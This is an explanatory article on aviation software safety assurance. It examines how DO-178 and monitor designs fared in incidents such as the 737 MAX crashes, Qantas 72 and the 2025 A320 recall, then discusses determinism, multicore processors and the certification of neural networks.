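In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood derive a similar bound for systems that run continuously, such as flight controls. They multiply A's failure rate per hour by the probability that B contains a fault, but consider only failures to finish a calculation on time. Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea more generally to a complex channel with a simple monitor. If the flight control computer's command program fails at 10^-5 per hour and the monitor has a one in 10,000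 chance of containing an error that could make it miss a wrong command, the product is 10^-9 per hour.

### What the manufacturer would still have to justify

One in 10,000 is the optimistic end of the range Littlewood and Rushby consider credible, which starts at one in 100. The manufacturer would have to support that figure with a very simple design, extensive analysis and preferably a mathematical proof. Even a proof leaves some doubt. Burns and Littlewood give the example of a method for checking whether messages on a widely used type of car data network arrive on time. Researchers published a proof of the method in 1994, and manufacturers used it to check the systems in at least 20 million cars. In 2007 other researchers found a flaw in the method that could make an unsafe network look safe.

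Both channels may also rely on the same wrong safety requirement or the same faulty sensor, in which case a fault-free monitor program won't help. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such shared causes. They suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value for a system like Sizewell B's, which raises the bound in the example from 10^-5 to about 2 × 10^-5. Even if much better channels reduced the product to 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8, the total would still be about 10^-5.

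They argue that careful design can make the shared term much smaller for an aircraft monitor, because the monitor's task is so different from that of the channel it checks. But for the flight control computer, the shared term and the product together have to stay within 10^-9 per hour, and the manufacturer again has to rely on engineering judgment for the shared term.

A monitor can also act when it shouldn't, and the command channel can't prevent this. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank for a while. A monitor had reset the electronics because it received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered implausible and therefore a sign of faulty data. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the roll rates were real and the monitor had worked as specified.

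## What incidents in service show about the method

The software in the A300 monitor that blanked the pilots' displays met its specification, but the specification was flawed. In several of the best-known events involving airliner software, investigators have likewise found that the code generally behaved as its developers intended. Engineers had made mistakes elsewhere, for example by misclassifying a hazard or failing to think of a case that needed a requirement.

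### A hazard rated too low

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tend to lift the nose when the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

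In October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 sent a false high value. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar sequence. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had classified unintended MCAS operation as major in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and correct it. Indonesian investigators put the assumed response time at about three seconds. Boeing's simulator sessions reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor value behind it. That value also sets off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews in the accidents had to work out what was wrong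 while dealing with these effects too. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

Because the condition was classified as major, a single failure was allowed to cause it. One sensor was therefore acceptable, and the corresponding assurance level was only C.

The assumption about pilots also greatly affected the numbers. If a sensor failure triggers the function once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 fails to recover, accidents occur at 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the unmodified fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. A single condition at the catastrophic limit would cause about 0.3 fatal accidents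 over the lifetime of the invented fleet.

None of the official investigations found that the MCAS code departed from its requirements. The code's level is less certain, because MCAS ran in a flight control computer alongside other functions, which may have needed a higher level than C. More rigorous coding would not have helped, since developers working to level A would have implemented the same single-sensor function. Classifying the failure condition as catastrophic would have helped, because Boeing would then have needed a second sensor and a detailed analysis of what could trigger MCAS. The accidents therefore provide strong evidence about the safety assessment of MCAS and very little about DO-178.

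The 737 MAX's cockpit display software did not meet its requirements. It was supposed to warn pilots on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing acknowledged the mistake in 2019, and the Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. DO-178's reviews and tests are meant to catch this kind of error.

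The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA says its 2024 circular also carries out section 115 of the Act by emphasising that applicants should clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, and pilots' response times to them.

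A reviewer can challenge a specific response time if it is written down. The explicit ban on single failures that the FAA adopted the same year would probably have made less difference, because it applies only to conditions that somebody has already classified as catastrophic.

### Cases the requirements left out

On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when it pitched up without any command from the pilots. It rose to about 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning sounded. The pilots regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

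The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the event to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit has several accelerometers so it can keep working if one fails. One had failed in June 2001, and the unit had correctly ignored it for four years. On the day of the flight, a second accelerometer failed. The software excluded the second but started using the first again, so the unit sent false accelerations to the flight computers and the autopilot.

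The Australian investigators called this a software anomaly that the original testing and certification had not detected. If the requirements said that an excluded accelerometer must stay excluded after a second failure, the programmers made an error. If the requirements didn't cover that case, the omission was in the requirements. Either way, the fault was in the logic for managing the spare accelerometers, which the developers had included to tolerate failures. Since the 777's flight controls use the unit's data, the unit's software would presumably have needed the highest development assurance level.

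The requirements error is clearer on Qantas Flight 72. On 7 October 2008 this Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it pitched down abruptly, and again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, including spikes in the angle of attack. The designers of the flight control computers had expected spikes. If a unit's value strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computer ignored it and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, the computer rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. The Australian investigators found one pattern that defeated this algorithm:

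| Time since the first spike began | Value from the faulty unit | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Spike | Began holding the last good value |
| Less than 1 second | Normal again | Kept holding, and did not reject the unit because the spike was too short |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike | Stopped holding and used the spike |

The computer responded to a false high angle of attack as if the aircraft were about to stall, moving the elevators by up to 10 degrees to push the nose down.

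Here the code did what its designers had specified, in computers whose functions require the most stringent software level. Better coverage of the code would probably not have revealed the problem, because tests could make every condition in the algorithm change the outcome, as MC/DC requires, without including two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A monitor channel built to the same requirement would also have accepted the spike.

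The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in that time is a rate of about 4 × 10^-8 per hour, which is within the limit for a hazardous condition but far above the limit for a catastrophic one. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 × 10^-10 to 2 × 10^-7, which is too wide to tell which limit the design met. Units of this model had produced such spikes of false data on three known occasions in 128 million operating hours, and the investigators never established what triggered them.

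Requirements can also fail to account for how two systems interact. Rushby mentions an aircraft whose leading edge slats retracted during takeoff because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched. Slats help the wing produce lift at low speed. Engineers who reviewed each system separately might have found nothing wrong.

### Three identical computers at touchdown

All three primary flight control computers on China Airlines Flight 202, an Airbus A330, failed at almost the same time as it touched down in Taipei on 14 June 2020. According to Ashmore and colleagues, summarising the Taiwanese investigation, the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually as hard as they could and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

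Each of these computers has a command channel and a monitor channel, much like the invented flight control computer. The Taiwanese investigators found that the timing of the two channels had drifted unusually far apart, so when the pilot moved the rudder pedals, the channels read different pedal positions and calculated different rudder commands. The difference exceeded the monitor's threshold, and the first computer shut itself down. The second took over, received the same pedal movements and shut down too, and so did the third.

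The same thing could happen to the invented computer, whose monitor allows a difference of 2 degrees. If the pilot commands the elevator to move at 40 degrees per second and one channel is 60 milliseconds behind the other, the two channels' positions differ by 2.4 degrees. Both channels are healthy, but the monitor disconnects the command channel if the difference lasts long enough.

Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without another event of this kind. Given this record, it would have been badly wrong to assume that the three computers fail independently. For three independent computers to fail together once in 8.7 million flights, each would have to fail on about one flight in 200, and airlines would have noticed that.

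As on the Qantas flight, the evidence suggests that the fault was in the design of the monitoring, not in code that departed from that design. The monitors shut the computers down when the difference exceeded the threshold, as the designers intended, but the designers had not allowed enough for channels being out of sync during a fast pedal movement. Primary flight controls need the most stringent software level, and a higher level would not have made three copies of the same program behave differently.

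Shutting down is normally the safe response to a disagreement, because another computer can take over. The A330 also has two secondary computers of a different design, which kept working. But several of the functions that help the aircraft stop depend on the primary computers, and it lost those functions when it had only the length of the runway in which to stop.

### A new software version and the A320 recall

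On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320, Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators (BEA) based on information from the American authorities, says the drop probably occurred while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was handing over to the other. The ELACs control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

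On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The same day, EASA ordered airlines to replace software version L104 with the previous version, L103+, before the affected aircraft flew again. In *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), Airbus told mechanics to change both ELACs on each aircraft because both ran the same version.

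FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that the recall order grounded about half of the worldwide fleet, which The National (2025) put at about 11,300 aircraft. Most aircraft needed only the older software, which took a few hours at most to install, but industry sources expected hundreds to need new hardware. For the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft, about 550 of which might have needed the change. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each, or $255 in labour.

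Airbus's explanation involves a "single event upset", in which a high-energy particle passes through a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. According to The SCSC Newsletter (2026), published by a British club for safety engineers, Airbus determined that the new software was susceptible to such upsets. Radiation researchers at the University of Surrey agreed that particles can disrupt aircraft electronics, but were puzzled by the word "intense" in the announcement. Radiation on the day of the incident was normal for that altitude, and a major solar event came almost two weeks later. This timing casts more doubt on the announcement's wording than on the idea of a flipped bit, since cosmic rays reach aircraft on ordinary days too.

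Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus offer a different explanation, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during handovers between ELACs, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They have not proved this in court. The two explanations could both be true, for example if corrupted data caused the handover or if the handover let the corrupted data have an effect.

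In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to the system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) suggests two speculative explanations for how a change of software could protect a computer from radiation. The hardware supplied with L104 might have been more sensitive, or the new program might have contained an action that depended on particularly vulnerable data.

If the second possibility is right, the event falls between the two categories the safety assessment relies on. A flipped bit is a random failure whose rate engineers can estimate, but whether it moves the elevator depends on how the program handles the corrupted value, which is a matter of design. Suppose, using invented figures, that important data suffer an upset once in 10,000 hours. If the old program's checks miss one upset in 100,000 and the new program's miss one in 1,000, the rate of wrong commands rises from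 10^-9 to 10^-7 per hour. The software change has made the random part of the fault tree a hundred times worse, although the hardware is the same.

The official findings remain tentative. The NTSB's preliminary report, dated 29 January 2026 according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, includes Airbus's concern about "ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". In July, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still attributes the finding to a preliminary Airbus assessment. It also lets airlines install suitable ELAC versions other than L103+. According to EASA, an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. The FAA adds that this could prevent continued safe flight and landing. A failure condition that severe is catastrophic,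 so it would call for the highest level of assurance.

Nobody has publicly established whether L104 met its requirements. If the requirements specified protection against upsets and the program lacked it, the verification missed a defect that DO-178C is supposed to catch. If the requirements didn't specify that protection, the case is more like Qantas 72.

Airbus replaced a version that had a long service record with one that was meant to be safer. FlightGlobal describes the update as protection against loss of control. In another message in the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, the writer finds it astonishing that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The older version's failure-free hours were not evidence that the changed parts of the new one were reliable. The same message quotes Thales, which makes the ELAC, as telling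 Reuters that the function concerned relied on software for which Thales was not responsible.

Some parts of the system also worked well in the recall. The order covering thousands of aircraft came only 29 days after a flight that lost 100 feet of altitude. Airlines knew which software version each computer had, and the previous version was still available and approved. DO-178C's objectives for controlling versions and changes exist partly to make this possible.

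### Requirements or coding

Rushby wrote in 2011 that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He based this on incident reports and anecdotal evidence. He saw a particular weakness in the step where engineers turn system requirements into software requirements.

An FAA-sponsored study by two Boeing authors partly supports him. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, examined eight real events and questioned ten Boeing specialists, each with more than 20 years in the industry. They chose Malaysia Airlines 124 for closer study because its effects had spread through several connected systems. They grouped the root causes under four headings:

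- incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements
- incorrect implementation of requirements that were otherwise correct
- inadequate analysis of the effects of a change
- incomplete or incorrect planning

DeSalvo and Fogarty looked specifically for events in which requirements might have played a part, so their study can't show how often requirements are to blame. They also acknowledge that working backwards from accidents doesn't uncover every kind of requirements problem, which is why they added the questionnaires.

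Their second heading may not contradict Rushby's claim that no failures came from programming, because the specialists drew on their experience of developing aircraft as well as on events in service. Programmers make mistakes during development, but reviews and tests against the requirements remove most of them before an aircraft carries passengers. The same tests don't catch wrong requirements. If DO-178 works as intended, most of the errors that remain in service should therefore be requirements errors, which is roughly what investigators find.

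There are exceptions, such as the missing sensor warning on the 737 MAX. Another is aAn overflow error in the Boeing 787's generator control units. In 2015, the FAA ordered operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power periodically, because a counter in these units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. All the units could then shut down together and cut off the aircraft's AC power. This looks much more like a programming error than a misunderstanding of what a generator should do. Boeing found it in a laboratory, not through an incident, so it doesn't refute Rushby's claim about failures in service, but it does show that such errors can get past certification.

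The distinction between requirements errors and coding errors is also not sharp. After an incident, an investigator can nearly always describe the fault as a missing requirement, such as "the computer shall tolerate two spikes 1.2 seconds apart" or "the counter shall not overflow". Only a few errors are clearly the programmer's alone, such as a plus sign where the requirement has a minus. If an investigator counts every unforeseen case as a requirements error, nearly all errors will fall into that category.

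Even so, the pattern is useful for deciding where to put more effort. DeSalvo and Fogarty found that existing guidance might not adequately cover functions spread across several systems, or knock-on effects that are acceptable one at a time but not together. They recommended better analysis of multiple failures, closer study of what a change could affect, and a clearer division of work between aircraft manufacturers and suppliers. The last two are relevant to the A320 recall, although nobody has shown that either would have prevented it.

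Rushby would extend safety analysis to the software requirements. He reports that the avionics company Rockwell Collins found model checking valuable. In model checking, a tool searches all the states a model can reach for one that violates a safety property, which someone still has to specify. A model of the A330's algorithm could have exposed the two-spike pattern if the engineers had used the tool to check whether a single faulty unit could ever command a dive.

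### What a good record can show

The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about 1.7 × 10^-7 per flight. If flights average two and a half hours, that is about 7 × 10^-8 per hour. This rate covers all causes, yet it is lower than the 10^-7 per hour that the British authority once allowed for system failures alone, although the definitions of an accident differ somewhat.

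Software has helped make flying safer. Rushby points out that improved ground proximity warning systems, which depend on software, have largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into terrain. These accidents used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

He could also write in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. That is harder to say after the two 737 MAX crashes. Neither aircraft would have crashed in that way without the MCAS software, though its programmers made no known error. The fairer test of DO-178 is to count only crashes that began with a departure from requirements. By that count the record can still be called clean, although the missing sensor warning contributed to the Lion Air crash. A fairer test of certification as a whole would count any harmful behaviour by software, and so would include the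 346 deaths.

Even on the narrower count, software can fail much more often than it causes accidents, because fail-safe design is meant to keep a failure from becoming an accident. The JetBlue aircraft's autopilot recovered within seconds, and the China Airlines pilots stopped the aircraft by hand. If monitors, backups and crews prevent accidents in 99 of every 100 dangerous software failures, software that fails dangerously at 10^-7 per hour will cause accidents at only 10^-9 per hour. Rushby suspected that the failure rate of recent software was "of the order of" 10^-7 per hour, or worse, because several incidents had occurred on aircraft types with far fewer than a billion hours in service.

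The rates from the two A330 events, about 4 × 10^-8 per hour and 1.1 × 10^-7 per flight, are consistent with this estimate but don't confirm it, because investigators calculated the exposure only after something had gone wrong. Many other programs have flown for as long without a known failure, and leaving them out makes software appear less reliable than it is.

Unnoticed failures have the opposite effect. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft that had passed rigorous development and testing, with dozens in operational use. Engineers fitted one with extra recording equipment for a weapons test and discovered that all its computers failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had coasted until they restarted, and the pilot had not noticed. Airliners record a lot of data, but a brief software failure may still go unreported if a backup covers it smoothly.

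It is also difficult to separate DO-178 from everything that accompanies it. Rushby lists several other possible reasons for the good record:

- Investigators study accidents and incidents thoroughly, and the lessons reach later standards.
- New airliners resemble old ones, and large innovations arrive only every 10 or 20 years.
- Few companies develop these systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture.
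- Aircraft manufacturers work closely with their suppliers.

Some of these protections may be weakening. In 2011, Rushby worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies without a tradition of safety work and supervising them less closely. He also cited a trend for flight software to double in size every two years. If the number of errors per line stayed constant, ten years of such growth would multiply the number of errors by 32. The accident record shows no comparable rise, but it doesn't show whether developers have reduced the number of errors per line or other protections have kept the additional errors from causing accidents.

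A better test would compare software developed to different levels. If the extra objectives at level A are worthwhile, level A programs should have fewer failures per hour than level B or C programs of similar size and use. Even a modest difference would be informative, because the less critical programs fail more often and their failures rarely endanger anyone. Manufacturers and airlines probably have much of this data in their problem reports and maintenance records. But as Rushby notes, they don't publish it, and outsiders learn about a failure only when it causes an incident that somebody investigates.

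## What it means for software to be deterministic, and why the standards assume it

The good record of airliner software comes almost entirely from programs that engineers call deterministic. They use this word for at least four different properties:

- A program is repeatable if it always produces the same output from the same inputs and the same stored information.
- It is bounded in time if it always finishes within a known limit.
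- It is specified if engineers have written down what it should do, precisely enough to tell whether any given output is right.
- It is traceable if each piece of code is there because of a requirement that a reviewer can identify.

Stored information matters because the same inputs can properly lead to different outputs when the stored information differs. Just after power-up on the ground, the flight control computer's monitor ignores a 3-degree difference between the channels, but a minute later the same difference would make it disconnect the command channel. The monitor is still repeatable because its stored information includes the time since power-up.

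### Programs with only some of the properties

A program can have some of these properties without the others:

| Program | Repeatable | Bounded in time | Specified | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an equation by improving a guess until the error is small, with no limit on the number of attempts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waits a random 1 to 8 milliseconds before it resends a message that collided with another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
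| Smooths the airspeed signal, under a requirement that says only "reduce noise" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neural network trained to copy an existing table of elevator positions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The message program is unpredictable by design, but a tester can still check its output because any wait between 1 and 8 milliseconds is correct. A reviewer can trace every line of the smoothing program to the requirement, but nobody can say whether a particular output is correct because the requirement doesn't specify how much noise to remove. A tester can check any output of the neural network against the table, which gives the correct position for every input, but a reviewer can't trace any of the numbers inside the network to a requirement.

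A program can also have all four properties and still be wrong. If the command channel's formula has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign, its results are still repeatable, it finishes on time, and it traces to a requirement. A test can reveal the error because the requirement specifies the right answer.

### Which activities depend on which property

Testers rely on repeatability when they rerun old tests after changing the monitor program, because they treat a different result as an effect of the change. If results also vary by chance, a pass is much weaker evidence that the program works. Suppose a timing error makes the monitor miss one wrong command in 10,000. A single test would almost certainly pass, and testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

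Developers must also be able to produce the same program twice. Holloway and Graydon point out that different versions of a compiler may produce slightly different code from the same source. DO-178C therefore includes an objective for controlling the tools and settings used to build the software. Otherwise, the program in the aircraft might not be exactly the one that passed the tests.

Timing analysis depends on there being a limit to how long the program can take. From level C upwards, the review of source code under DO-178C covers this limit, called the worst-case execution time. The monitor's comparison routine has to run every 20 milliseconds. Engineers who time it in a thousand tests may still miss the slowest path through the code, so they need an argument that no path takes longer than the limit.

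Testing against requirements depends on specified behaviour, because the requirement supplies the expected result. Without a requirement, a tester can record what the program did but can't judge whether it was correct.

Tracing and structural coverage analysis depend on a match between requirements and code. Rushby explains that MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A, helps enforce this match. Tests derived from the requirements can exercise every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the branching. If the smoothing program has ten branches and its only requirement is "reduce noise", tests derived from it will probably miss some branches. Rushby warns that a substitute for MC/DC that only made testing thorough would lose this benefit.

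### What DO-178 requires

The clearest rule on determinism is in the older DO-178B, which allowed developers to qualify a development tool only if it was deterministic, meaning that it gave the same output for the same input data in the same environment. None of DO-178C's 71 objectives outright requires airborne software to be deterministic.

In an order on software approval, the FAA (2003) called the usual interpretation of this rule "often too restrictive". It preferred to ask whether the output could be shown to be correct. A tool that might produce several outputs from the same input counted as deterministic if all of them were correct. For example, a drawing tool may list the parts of a diagram in an order that its user can't control, but every version of the list describes the same diagram. The FAA kept the strict interpretation for tools that affect the final program in the aircraft.

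An FAA study of development tools found widespread confusion about the rule that such tools be deterministic. Companies complained that they didn't know how to show that a tool met it. One vendor had only indirect evidence, from more than 6,000 past models. Another company pointed out that a tool might take a few minutes or an hour to generate the same code, which didn't matter as long as the code was right. For a flight control program, the time matters a great deal. The researchers suggested replacing "deterministic" with "predictable", which they thought would be easier to measure.

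### Why the four properties used to come together

RTCA's committee wrote DO-178B between 1989 and 1992, when a typical flight control program ran in a fixed cycle. It read the sensors, used control engineers' formulas to calculate the outputs, sent them, and waited for the next cycle. Programmers wrote the code by hand from written requirements, so it was specified and traceable. The manufacturer of a simple processor listed how many clock cycles each instruction took, so engineers could add up the cycles along the longest path. A program like this had all four properties, so the committee had little reason to distinguish them.

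This explanation is partly an inference from the dates and the objectives. But Holloway quotes a statement in DO-178C's supporting document that the standard "heavily borrows from standard software engineering principles". The committee that wrote DO-178C was also told to keep it compatible with DO-178B, so much of the earlier practice survived the revision. Rushby finds that the parts about aircraft requirements have aged well, but that the parts about programming and testing fit newer methods less well.

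Even in the early 1990s, a program that ran two tasks at once could give different results from the same inputs. The FAA's tool study explains that languages such as Ada run concurrent tasks in an order that can vary. Suppose a stored value is 10, one task doubles it and another adds 5. The result is 25 if the doubling comes first and 30 if the addition does. In "synchronous" languages such as Lustre, which the study reports that engineers use for Airbus control software, the compiler sets the order once and the program runs the tasks in that order every time.

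Faster processors then made timing harder to predict. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that on all current processors, the time an instruction takes depends on what the processor did before. One reason is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. If a routine reads 10,000 values from the cache at 2 nanoseconds each, the reads take 0.02 milliseconds. If it has to fetch them all from main memory at 100 nanoseconds each, the output is the same but the reads take 1 millisecond. Unless engineers can show which values will be in the cache, they have to assume the longer time.

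### Multicore processors

A multicore processor has several cores that can each run a program at the same time. The cores usually share memory, caches and the connections between them, so one program can slow another down even if the two exchange no data.

Suppose the monitor's comparison routine reads memory 40,000 times and takes at most 8 milliseconds when it runs alone. The manufacturer then puts a maintenance program on a second core. If each of the routine's reads now waits up to 0.4 microseconds for the other core, the waits can add up to 16 milliseconds. Even though its code hasn't changed, the routine can now take 24 milliseconds and may not finish before its next run is due.

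Sharing can also affect the output. The order in which the processor carries out requests from different cores may vary between runs, so the monitor might read a new elevator position together with an old airspeed.

The European and American guidance on these processors is nearly identical. It consists of EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), also known as AC 20-193. It applies when at least two cores are active and at least one program on the processor is at level A, B or C. For levels A and B, the applicant should:

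- record the processor's settings, including any energy-saving features that could change its speed while it runs
- find the "interference channels", which are the ways in which programs on different cores could affect each other, and verify that the chosen protection against them works
- show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the processor can supply, even in the worst case
- verify that every program works correctly and has enough time when all of them are running
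- test the exchange of data between programs, including any exchange through shared memory
- provide a way to detect failures inside the processor and keep their effects within the equipment

In the example, the manufacturer could limit the maintenance program to 15,000 memory accesses in each 20-millisecond cycle. If each access delays the monitor by at most 0.4 microseconds, the delays total at most 6 milliseconds, and the routine always finishes within 14 milliseconds. Its time still varies from run to run, but it has a limit again.

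If protections like this ensure that no program can corrupt another's data or take more than its share of time and other resources, the applicant may test each program separately. The FAA calls this "robust partitioning". Without it, the applicant has to use the real processor, with everything else running, to test any program that is still open to interference. Simulations are less reliable because manufacturers keep the processors' internal mechanisms secret. If nothing on the processor is above level C and the safety analysis doesn't require partitioning, the applicant may skip the interference analysis, but then has to test all the programs together.

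The objectives don't apply between two cores that run the same software in lockstep so that the system can compare their outputs. They also don't cover systems that move programs between cores during operation, unless the applicant shows that strict limits keep the behaviour deterministic. The FAA gives no guidance on simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several instruction sequences at once, because it thinks too little is known about it yet.

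Rapita Systems argues that nobody can demonstrate determinism for a multicore processor under DO-178C's definition. The multicore guidance instead uses the definition in DO-297, a standard for computers that several aircraft systems share. Under this definition, a deterministic system produces a predictable outcome "in a specific period of time with repeatability". It requires repeatable output and bounded time, but not specified behaviour or traceable code, so a neural network could satisfy it.

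### A frozen neural network

A neural network calculates its output by multiplying its inputs by a large set of numbers, called weights, and adding up the results in several layers. A training program, rather than the developers, chooses the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs are close to the right answers for a set of examples. If the developers then freeze the weights, the network stays the same in service.

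Suppose the manufacturer of the invented airliner adds a frozen network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The network is repeatable because it gives the same answer for the same image, provided the processor does the arithmetic in the same order. Its running time is bounded because it does the same number of calculations for every image. If it needs 5 million multiplications and the processor does a billion per second, they take 5 milliseconds.

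Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that DO-178C breaks down for AI systems because a network's behaviour doesn't follow directly from its requirements. This would remain a problem even if the network gave the same answer every time. Zietsman also gives a weaker reason, that AI systems are "non-deterministic". This is true of a language model that picks each word partly at random, but developers can turn the random choice off, and a network that finds runways makes no random choices.

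The code that runs the network is short and easy to trace. For each unit in the network, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The same code could run a network that recognises cats, because what a network does depends on its weights. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) considers the weights at least as important as the code, and notes that people can't directly understand them.

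DO-178C already covers data that developers keep in files separate from the code. At every level from D to A, the developers have to show that each file is correct and complete. A reviewer can check the monitor's limit of 2 degrees against the requirement that specifies it. But no requirement specifies whether weight number 2,417,305 in the network should be −0.0382 or −0.0381. Changing it slightly might slightly alter the network's answers for thousands of images.

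*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains why developers can't solve this by writing better low-level requirements. If engineers could break "find the runway" down into such requirements, they could write an ordinary program instead. They use a network because nobody has managed to do so, which means the difficulty comes from the task and not from neural networks as such.

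Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the low-level requirements with the training examples, network design and training settings that produced the weights. Developers would divide the network's operating conditions into categories and trace each training example to one of them. For the runway network, the categories might include night, rain and snow. A reviewer could then notice if there were no images of snow. But even if every category had plenty of images, the reviewer wouldn't know what the network had learned from them.

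Structural coverage reveals even less. Apart from counting through the units, the network's code makes only one decision, which is whether a total is negative. This decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only one true and one false result. In a network with thousands of units, one image will almost certainly produce both, so a single test can achieve the full coverage required for level A. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would leave the coverage complete, but the network would no longer find runways.

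In an ordinary program, different situations tend to lead to different branches, so a branch that no test has run points to a situation that nobody tested. A neural network distinguishes situations through its weights. If it has 1,000 units that can each output zero or a non-zero value, there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, conceivable patterns, which is too many to test. Testers could treat each unit as a separate decision and look for images that switch it on (non-zero) and off (zero). But no requirement specifies when a particular unit should be on, so they couldn't tell whether it had switched on for the right images.

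Developers can still test the finished network against its high-level requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that it can't be expected to pass every test, so testing produces a success rate. Proving a very low failure rate again requires a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one runway in a million, testers would need about three million independent, representative images without a miss. The SW&AEH Task Force left machine learning out of its criteria because the challenges "go far beyond the development assurance topics".

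### Why specified behaviour matters most

A statement of what the software should do is arguably more important than repeatability, although every test result depends on repeatability to some extent. The FAA was willing to accept development tools with varying output if every variation was correct, and nobody can establish that without a statement of what is correct. A time limit also has little value unless a requirement sets a deadline. If the monitor sometimes ran late, designers could add a timer that disconnects the command channel whenever the monitor misses its deadline, but only if they knew the deadline.

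Traceability is less necessary when the behaviour is fully specified. If the network that copies the table of elevator positions took two 12-bit inputs, testers could compare its output with the table for every possible input. That would be good evidence that the network was correct, even though none of its weights could be traced to a requirement.

On Qantas Flight 72, by contrast, more consistent timing or better tracing would not have changed how the computers responded to two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the designers had not specified what should happen in that case.

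Nobody can write a rule that gives the runway network's correct output for every image the camera might take. A person has to specify the right answer by marking the runway in each image, so testers can check the network only on images that someone has already marked.

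## How regulators are treating machine-learned components

Tracing and structural coverage reveal little about the runway network's weights, so EASA proposes a substitute called "learning assurance", in which developers supply evidence about the training data, the training process, and the network's performance on new images. At the end of 2026, this approach exists mostly in drafts. Neither EASA nor the FAA has adopted general requirements for learned components in aircraft, and the industry standard meant to support such requirements is unfinished.

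### Where the rules stand

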